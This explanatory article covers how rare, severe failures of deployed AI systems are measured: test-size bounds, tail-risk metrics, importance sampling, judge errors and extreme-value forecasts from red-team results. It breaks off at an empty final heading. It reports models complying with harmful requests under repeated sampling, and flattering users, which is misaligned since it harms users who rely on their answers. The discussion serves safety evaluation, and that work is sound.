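# Rare but severe failures of deployed AI systems: measurement, harm to users and loss of trust

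## Why a low average error rate can hide severe harm

Developers, regulators and customers usually judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by an average, such as the share of questions a chatbot answers correctly or the number of crashes per million miles for a driverless car. A user can make a good guess from such an average about how the system will behave next time, but can learn very little about the worst thing it will do this year. A system can be right almost always and still, very rarely, produce an output that puts somebody in hospital. This is a tail-risk failure, a rare and severely harmful output or action of an AI system. The name comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution is the thin part at its far end that contains extreme and uncommon values.

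### Failure rate, exposure and severity

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. The chatbot nearly always gives the right dose, but once in a million answers it misplaces a decimal point and gives ten times the right dose. The failure rate is the share of uses in which a defined failure occurs, here one in a million. Exposure is the number of uses, users or miles over which the failure could have occurred, here the number of times parents ask the question. Severity is how much harm a failure does, which here might be liver damage in a small child. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", which covers failure rate and severity. Estimating how many children get hurt also requires knowing the exposure.

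A failure rate means little unless the reader knows what the tester divided by. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's published safety results for its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts (the texts users send to the model), 1,640 responses in all, and reported that four prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The failure rate per response matters because users receive responses, but an outsider cannot calculate it from the published figures.

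The severity of a wrong dose depends on the parent as well as the chatbot, because the error does not harm a child whose parent follows the label on the bottle instead. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system, and reliance is whether they actually use or follow it. Neither guarantees the other, since a tired parent may follow a chatbot they do not much trust, and another may trust it but still check the label.

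### The effect of scale

Even a failure rate as low as one in a million produces an average of one failure a day in a system with a million uses a day. Some days will have no failures and others will have two or three.

If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n uses in a day succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a million uses a day and a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure that day is about 63%. Over a week, the expected number of failures rises to 7, and the chance of no failures drops below one in a thousand.

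*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two figures in a footnote and approximates the chance of a failure as n times p, which equals 1. That is the correct expected number of failures, but it is too high as a probability, because the approximation works only when n times p is well below 1. At a thousand uses a day, for instance, n times p and the actual probability are both about 0.1%.

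Users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If one message in a million led to a severe failure, there would be 2,500 severe failures a day, or about one every 35 seconds. This rate is hypothetical. The true rate is unknown and differs between kinds of failure, and most messages, such as requests to shorten an email, offer no opportunity for serious harm. The count also depends on whether the rate is per message or per user. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A failure that affected one user in a million, however many messages each user sent, would harm about a thousand people.

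The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for software. Copies of one model share the same internal parameters, so a question that leads one copy to give a wrong dose may well lead all of them to do so, whereas a thousand pharmacists would misread different labels on different days. Suppose a fault in a shared component appears on one day in a hundred and causes 100 harmful failures among that day's million uses. The average failure rate is still one in a million and the expected number of failures is still one a day, because neither figure depends on independence. But the chance of at least one failure on a given day falls from 63% to 1%, so the operator sees no failures on an average of 99 days out of 100.

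This makes the shared fault harder to detect, which the average error rate does not reflect. The operator should expect months without failures whether the system is faultless or has this fault, so a long run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if failures were independent. It is hard to say how often real systems fail in this way. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have raised concerns about correlated failures among interacting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), but that the evidence remains limited.

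### What a clean test can rule out

Testing a system before release works for finding common failures. When failures are rare, a test usually finds none, and the tester has to decide how much that result shows about the risk. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this as a problem of resolution, because direct evaluation is too coarse to estimate the probability of rare severe behaviour with any precision.

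Medical statisticians faced the same problem decades earlier, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the standard treatment in 1983. Their answer, known as the rule of three, is that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

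If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n times p of about 3.0, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would have a probability below 5%, so the tester rules those rates out at the 95% level.

With 3,000 failure-free trials, the bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000. To lower it to 1 in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure, which equals three days of public use at a million uses a day. If one of those trials failed, the bound would rise to about 1.6 in a million, and the tester would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in a million.

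Safety tests of AI models are much smaller than this. Kaur examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which holds 2,100. If none of those 2,100 prompts produces harmful output, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 701. For AdvBench, a much-cited set of 520 harmful requests, the bound is 1 in 174. A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would still produce none in a 520-prompt test 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce none 95% of the time. Someone who initially considered rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely, and then saw 520 prompts produce no harm, should still assign a probability of about 44% to the higher rate.

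Kaur does not conclude from this that such tests are worthless, and that seems right. If a harm occurs once in a hundred prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing it, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. The problem arises when a developer reports "no harmful outputs observed" for a kind of harm that would be unacceptable at one in a million. An honest report would give the upper bound on the harm's rate, which can be calculated with one division.

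Readers may mistake the bound for an estimate of the failure rate. They might multiply the bound of 1 in 1,000 by a million daily uses and predict 1,000 failures a day, even though the system never failed in the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using 95% bounds this way in later calculations. It recommends that analysts instead state what they already believed about the rate, update that belief on the failure-free trials, and carry the whole range of uncertainty forward. The advice is sound, though it is not obvious where a well-founded prior belief about a new AI model would come from. Estimating the rate as zero failures divided by n trials is no better than using the bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites an objection from reliability engineering, where analysts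 must often judge components that have never failed. The objection is that this estimate gives an unobserved failure a probability of zero, which is useless to anyone trying to guard against it.

The other misreading is to forget that the rule, like the 63%, assumes independence. Test writers often produce families of prompts by varying one template, and a model that handles one variant safely tends to handle the others safely too. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 3,000 prompts then gives about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound loosens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300. Kaur says the correction is rough, but its direction is certain. The rule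 also bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test, which may differ from what users send.

### Averaging over the worst cases

AI systems cause harms of many sizes, and averaging those harms can make two very different systems look alike. Suppose two systems are each used 1,000 times. In system A, 990 uses do no harm, 9 do 1 unit of harm each, and 1 does 1,000 units. In system B, every use does 1.009 units. Both systems have a mean harm of 1.009 units per use, but a single disastrous use causes almost all of A's harm.

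Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure used in finance, can distinguish systems that have the same average harm but different worst cases. It is the average harm across a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) presents a method for minimising CVaR in investment portfolios, as an alternative to using the more popular value at risk (VaR). The 99% VaR is the smallest amount that losses stay within 99% of the time, and the 99% CVaR is the average loss in the remaining 1% of cases.

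The worst 1% of system A's uses consists of 10 uses, 9 that caused 1 unit of harm each and 1 that caused 1,000. Their average is 100.9 units (1,009 divided by 10). For system B, any 10 uses average 1.009 units.

| Measure of harm per use | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.009 | 1.009 |
| 99% value at risk | 0 | 1.009 |
| 99% conditional value at risk (worst 1%) | 100.9 | 1.009 |

In the middle row, A's VaR is zero because 99% of its uses do no harm. VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how severe the harms in the tail are, so a buyer who went by VaR would choose A, even though it is the system with the disaster.

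Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary smoothly, but test results have many cases with exactly the same loss, like A's 990 zeros. If an analyst computes CVaR by averaging every case at or above the VaR, the threshold for system A is zero, so every use qualifies and the result is the overall average of 1.009. The analyst has to average exactly the 10 worst uses instead. A follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to losses with such repeated values.

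CVaR does not solve the problem of sample size either. A tester who runs system A 300 times has a 74% chance of missing the 1,000-unit failure, in which case the tester will report a worst-1% average of 1 or less.

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied the measure to language models, the kind of AI that underlies chatbots. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, had three models score the responses for harm, and averaged the scores on each model's worst 5% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a slightly higher worst-5% average (3.78 against 3.50). They are the only two models that change places when the 11 are ranked by worst-5% average instead of by mean, so on this evidence the mean hid rather little about which models were worst. But the worst 5% of 901 difficult prompts is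 about 45 prompts, and a failure that occurs once in a million uses would almost certainly not be among them. Two of the three judges were also among the 11 models tested, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out best, although the judges did not know which model had written which response.

CVaR requires a common scale of harm, which AI evaluation mostly lacks. Financial losses are already measured in money, but to average a wrong dose with a libel and a leaked address, someone has to decide how many of one are as bad as one of another. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as only "ordinally meaningful", meaning that a higher score indicates more harm but the distance between two scores has no definite meaning. Averaging such scores can reverse a comparison between systems. If the four amounts of harm in the example (0, 1, 1.009 and 1,000) are replaced by their ranks (0, 1,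 2 and 3), their order stays the same, but system A's worst-1% average becomes 1.2 and system B's becomes 2. System A then looks safer, although it is the system that caused the harm of 1,000.

Different harms could be measured on an existing scale, such as money, which courts use for injuries, or years of healthy life, which health economists use. But libel is hard to measure in years of healthy life, and many people object to putting a monetary value on a death. Some people also think that no number of small annoyances adds up to one dead child. Whatever the units, they will deny that systems A and B were ever equal on average, and will want deaths counted separately. Counting each kind of harm separately avoids the need for an exchange rate, but leaves no single worst 1% to average. If one system does better on deaths and another on leaked addresses, whoever chooses between them still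 has to weigh one harm against the other.

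## Estimating the probability of a rare harmful output

The same question can get different answers from a chatbot because its language model generates text with an element of chance. The model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A prompt therefore has a probability of producing a harmful answer, and a tester who asks the paracetamol question once and gets the right dose cannot conclude that the prompt is safe.

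*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model with different random seeds and temperatures (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals, partial help and full compliance. Some of this variation came from the separate language model that classified the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with mixed replies was 32% with one classifier and 27% with another.

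The elicitation probability is the probability that one fixed input makes a model produce a specified behaviour. Let c be the prompt, x a complete answer, and p(x | c) the probability that the model gives answer x to prompt c, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Let h(x, c) be 1 if the answer counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. Then, adding over all possible answers,

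Q(c) = Σ p(x | c) × h(x, c).

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this term, while Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query risk. The failure rate is the average of Q(c) over the prompts users actually send. Q(c) depends on the temperature, on any hidden instructions the operator adds to the prompt, and on who or what decides h, so a figure without these details is incomplete.

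### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and used them without jailbreaks (tricks for getting around refusals). Each of five open models answered every request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and 10,000 times with random sampling at temperature 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

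| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more.

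The right-hand column counts a request if at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful. It therefore describes what a very persistent person could get, or what a very large number of people asking the same thing would get between them, rather than the chance that a user meets a harmful answer. The software also chose tokens differently for the two columns, so repetition may not explain the whole rise.

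These five models provide little evidence about current frontier systems. They have between 1 billion and about 14 billion parameters and answer without reasoning first, and Angell and colleagues tested them on single questions, not conversations. Companies also put filters around their main products, which would stop some harmful answers before a user saw them. The measured rates therefore do not apply to frontier models, whose rates could be far lower. But any model that samples from its full vocabulary, including a frontier model, gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so even a hundred refusals do not show how small the probability of a harmful answer is.

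### Importance sampling

Measuring a small probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. If 10 of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, getting the standard error down to 10% of that value takes about a million samples for that one prompt.

Importance sampling means drawing answers from a different source, in which harm is common, and then reweighting them. Statisticians call this source the proposal distribution. Write p(x) for the probability of an answer under the model being tested and q(x) for its probability under the proposal, with the prompt held fixed. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x) changes nothing:

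Q = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x) over answers drawn from the proposal. To estimate this average, the tester samples k answers from the proposal, gives each harmful answer a weight of p(x) / q(x) and each harmless one a weight of zero, then divides the total by k. If q(x) is a thousand times p(x), a harmful answer gets a weight of one thousandth. Anyone who can run both models can calculate p(x) and q(x), because each model computes a probability for every token.

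The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out at the true value. Each weighted draw has expected value Q by the identity above, and so does the mean of k draws. This holds only if q(x) is above zero for every harmful answer that the tested model could give, since the estimate leaves out any answer that the proposal never produces.

An unbiased estimate can still be a bad one. Its variance is

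(1/k) × [Σ p(x)² × h(x) / q(x) − Q²],

and q(x) stands in the denominator, so a harmful answer that is fairly likely under the tested model and very unlikely under the proposal makes the variance enormous. The best possible proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal Q exactly and one sample would be enough, but nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the answer.

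Suppose that, for one wording of the dosing question, a chatbot misplaces the decimal point in 9 answers out of 100,000 and writes teaspoons instead of millilitres in 1 out of 100,000. The true elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The table gives two proposals, each of which produces a dangerous answer half the time.

| Answer | Probability under the chatbot | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
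|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced decimal point | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Teaspoons for millilitres | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.499 | 0.00002 |
| Correct dose | 0.9999 | 0.5 | counts as 0 | 0.5 | counts as 0 |

Of 500 samples from the good proposal, about 250 are dangerous, each with a weight of 0.0002. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 5 million answers to reach the same precision.

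With 500 samples from the poor proposal, there is a 61% chance that no answer has a misplaced decimal point. The tester then has about 250 teaspoon errors and an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In another 30% of runs, exactly one answer has a misplaced decimal point, and the estimate is nearly twice the true value. These errors cancel over many runs, as the proof shows, but a tester usually does only one. A run that misses the decimal errors also looks precise, because its weights are all alike and the standard error calculated from them is again about 4.5%. The tester cannot tell from the data that the more common of the two failures is missing.

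Angell and colleagues built their proposal model by altering the tested model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They kept it close to the original by blending the two models or by switching to the original partway through the answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of these changes, aiming for low variance. Closeness matters because the weight of a long answer is a product of many ratios, one for each token. If one model makes each of 300 tokens just 2% more probable than the other does, their probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 380.

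They report that the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They also tried it on two models with harmless but leading questions, where the failures were inventing facts and flattering the user's opinions. It helped more with flattery, the rarer failure. A gain of 10 to 20 is well short of the 10,000 in the dosing example, about as one would expect from a real proposal, but it would still cut a month of testing to two or three days.

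The comparison with brute force is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy for the smallest probabilities. Each brute-force estimate came from 10,000 samples, and the comparison excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. But the method also produced estimates such as 5 in a trillion, for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. No practical test could confirm that estimate, and a proposal that misses a common kind of harmful answer would also produce a very low one.

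The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to trick the model being tested. For the request above, the rewording with the highest estimate asked for ways to "belittle" someone and raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to 1.5 in 1,000. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling did find harmful answers sooner for the rewordings with the highest estimates. A low probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a near-identical one, and forecasting the risk for unseen prompts requires estimates for many prompts.

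### Other estimators and their assumptions

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this form of the problem, which is to estimate how likely a random string of tokens is to make a model output a particular token next. The model always picks its most probable token, so only the prompt is random. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities for transformers with one, two and four layers by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and kept target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 runs.

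Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produce the token, did best. Activation extrapolation came second. It fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and estimates the tail from the fit. Wu and Hilton are still interested in this method because it doesn't require finding an example of the failure. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. They also concede that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer could filter out a dangerous one.

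Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same setting and found that for the rarest tokens the search often failed and importance sampling returned zero. The best of the earlier extrapolation methods tended to overestimate the probability. Their own method had less bias, but which of the two scored better depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. I expect most auditors would prefer the method that tends to overestimate when a failure could kill someone.

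In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply methods that physicists use to study rare molecular events. They fix the prompt and study whole answers, as Angell and colleagues do, but they do not need an altered model. Their procedure cuts an existing answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme values of some score. Repeating this with increasingly strong preferences produces samples far into the tail of the score's distribution, and reweighting them recovers the original probabilities.

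Dorman and colleagues tested their method for estimating the probability of rare outputs on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They scored the stories by reading difficulty. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts were enough to study outcomes whose probability the method estimates at one in a hundred trillion. For the rarest outcomes, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the run was twice as long, so the researchers trust them only to the right order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes gradually. Reading difficulty does, but a dose given in an answer is either dangerous or not, so a tester would first have to devise a measure of how close a harmless answer is to a dangerous one.

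Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one complete sampled answer), extrapolate instead of reweighting. They mix a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions, measure how often the mixtures comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model alone. If compliance is 10% when the original makes up 60% of the mixture, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the trend gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 at 100%. The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate keeps falling linearly beyond the measured mixtures, which Pernice and Aranguri describe as an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

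The saving of up to 30 times comes from a test on one model, Qwen 3 4B. The method had to separate prompts that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from prompts that it never complied with. A method can sort prompts well and still misestimate the probability of compliance for each one by a factor of ten. The method beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling used the less safe variant without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues relied on.

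*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful and discard some of the others. When one partial answer becomes ten, each copy carries a tenth of the original's weight, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions of which answers will turn harmful are poor.

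On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. However, these harms were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Estimates from the method of Angell and colleagues varied more between runs than direct sampling would have with the same budget. A rival team ran that test on a tiny story model, but it shows that importance sampling does not always improve on direct sampling.

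Liu and colleagues also widened the definition of toxicity after sampling and reused the old samples. At the widest definition, the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate that was 58% too low because, as in the dosing example, the proposal had concentrated on one kind of harm and rarely produced the kinds added later. Most versions of the new method were off by no more than about 2%.

| Work | What varies | What it estimates | What it relies on |
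|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The prompt | Chance that the next token is a chosen one | Prompt tokens drawn independently |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer | Chance of an answer judged harmful | Access to the model's weights; a proposal that covers every kind of harm |
| Dorman and colleagues | The answer | Chance of an extreme score | A score that changes gradually |
| Pernice and Aranguri | The answer | Chance of compliance | A less safe variant; a trend that stays straight |
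| Liu and colleagues | The answer | Chance that a score passes a threshold | Access to the model's internals; early signs of harm in partial answers |

### Errors by the automated judge

Nobody can read 3 million answers, so all of these methods leave it to software to decide which answers count, and for harm the software is usually another language model. Its mistakes matter more as harm gets rarer. Let r be the judge's recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation, which in this notation is

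flagged rate = r × Q + f × (1 − Q).

If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags about 1.01% of answers. That is about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than 1 in 100 flags are real. Poor recall distorts the estimate much less. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers halves the number of correct flags, whereas false positives add an amount that does not shrink as harm gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare violations of content rules, where the relative error grows with the false-positive rate divided by the true rate.

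Importance sampling does not correct for the judge's false flags, because it estimates the rate at which the judge flags answers, rightly or wrongly. It can even increase the effect of a single mistake. In the dosing example, a correct answer has a weight of about 2 under the good proposal. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 500 answers, the estimate rises by 0.004, or 40 times the true probability.

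Published false-positive rates are often far above 1%. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models and settings on conversations between people and AI companions, and they wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 flagged 26%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 answers labelled by people. A purpose-built classifier had a recall of 97% and a precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) of 84%, while three general chat models had recalls between 6% and 65%. Precision depends on how common harm is in the test set. If half of the 596 answers were harmful, the classifier's false-positive rate would be about 19%. At that rate, if 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, about one in 2,000 of its flags would be correct.

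Even rare errors by the judge could distort the repeated-sampling results. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B were ever flagged, so even if every flag was false, the judge's false-positive rate on Olmo's answers was about 2 in 100,000, assuming that errors fell evenly across requests. But plain refusals are probably easy to recognise, and the judge may do worse on Llama's answers, where a false-positive rate of 1.3 in 10,000 would be enough to produce the whole 74%.

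*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, at a threshold equivalent to the one Angell and colleagues used. Many turned out to be harmless, and methods that draw large numbers of samples were especially prone to collecting false flags. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful answers from the harmless ones. The collection contained only answers that one judge had already flagged, so it provides little evidence about accuracy on ordinary refusals, and most of the answers came from deliberate attacks. The findings still give some reason for concern about rare-event estimates, which consist of flagged answers.

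*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a statistical correction in which people label a sample of answers and the tester uses it to estimate r and f. Solving the relation above for the true rate then gives (flagged rate − f) / (r − f). This works well for common failures, but for a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a judge with a false-positive rate of 1%, the tester would have to know f to within about 1 in 100,000, which takes roughly 100 million labelled harmless answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close together, and that reusing it for another model assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges' accuracy changed with the model and the type of attack.

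When harms are rare, it takes less work to have people read the flagged answers, about 250 in the dosing example, and remove the false flags before calculating the estimate. This is harder when a classifier screens millions of live conversations. Reading only the flagged answers won't find harmful ones that the judge missed, so people also need to read some unflagged answers, starting with those that have the largest weights.

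## Forecasting the worst case in deployment from a small test

A tester with accurate elicitation probabilities for 1,000 prompts still does not know the probability for the riskiest prompt that users will send, because that prompt is probably not among the 1,000. Importance sampling over answers cannot estimate that probability, since it requires the tester to already have the prompt. The tester has to extrapolate from tested prompts to untested ones.

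Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for forecasting the worst case in deployment from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behavior being tested for. The largest such probability in a set of prompts tends to rise regularly as the set grows, and the method extends that pattern to the number of prompts expected in deployment. Anthropic's summary compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

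### Extending the line

The tester draws inputs at random from the kind of traffic that the deployed system will receive, estimates the elicitation probability p of each, and converts it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score counts as one that about 1 input in 1,000 reaches, the second highest as one that 2 in 1,000 reach, and so on. Statisticians call the share of all inputs that score above ψ the survival function, S(ψ). The tester fits a straight line to the ten points,

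log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that one input in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a. Undoing the two logarithms turns that score back into a probability.

The first logarithm spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. The second is needed because a line fitted to log p alone would eventually predict a probability above 1.

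Suppose a tester tries 1,000 wordings of the paracetamol question. The wording at the top 1-in-100 level has a 0.0001 probability of a dangerous answer, and the wording at the top 1-in-1,000 level has a probability of 0.001. From the first to the second, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. A straight line on the score scale means that −log p falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in rarity, so the tester can forecast each further level by multiplying −log p by three quarters.

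| Rarity of the input | −log p | Score ψ | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The worst of 100,000 wordings should have about a 2% chance of producing a dangerous answer, 20 times the highest probability in the test.

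The forecast is sensitive to the highest probabilities in the test set. If the probability at the 1-in-1,000 level were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the same calculation would give 0.6% for the 1-in-100,000 wording, and if it were 0.002, it would give 6%. A line fitted to ten points is steadier than one drawn through two, but all ten points come from the same test, and errors in estimating their probabilities carry through to the forecast.

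### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. If the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a fixed distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, in which the largest value can be many times the second largest. The reversed Weibull family covers quantities with an upper limit. The Gumbel family covers many of the tails in between, including the exponential and the normal.

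Under a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the probability that the largest score exceeds x is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β). When x is high, ε is small and the probability is almost equal to ε, so its logarithm is close to −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. The largest of m scores exceeds a high threshold about m times as often as a single score does. This factor of m only shifts the logarithm by a constant, so the log probability for a single score is also close to a straight line, with the same slope.

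This does not explain why elicitation scores should belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with training, where a model's loss, an average of −log p, falls as a power of the amount of computation. Searching more prompts for a high probability is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the best prompt might fall as a power of the number of prompts, which is the relationship the straight line describes. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line fits any particular model.

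Extrapolating along a straight line can fail even when the scores belong to the Gumbel family. Normally distributed scores belong to it, but their log survival curve keeps bending downwards. A short stretch of the curve looks straight, so a line that fits well between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 can still be wrong at 1 in a million.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three quantities. The first, worst-query risk, is the highest elicitation probability among a given number of inputs, such as the 2% in the example. It matters most when somebody can find the worst prompt and send it repeatedly or share it.

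Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it is the share of prompts that produce the behaviour more often than not. In the example, extending the line from the 1-in-1,000 level until the elicitation probability reaches 50% takes eight more tenfold steps, so only about one wording in 100 billion would reach that threshold.

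Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each of n inputs gets a single answer. If their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one dangerous answer across all queries is the measure closest to ordinary use of a deployed chatbot, and it can be much larger than worst-query risk. If the line in the example holds throughout the riskiest 1% of the 100,000 wordings, those 1,000 wordings together produce about 0.5 dangerous answers on average. The chance of at least one is then about 40%, although no single wording is likely to have a probability much above 2%. Blocking the worst wording would therefore hardly reduce the overall chance.

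### How accurate the forecasts were

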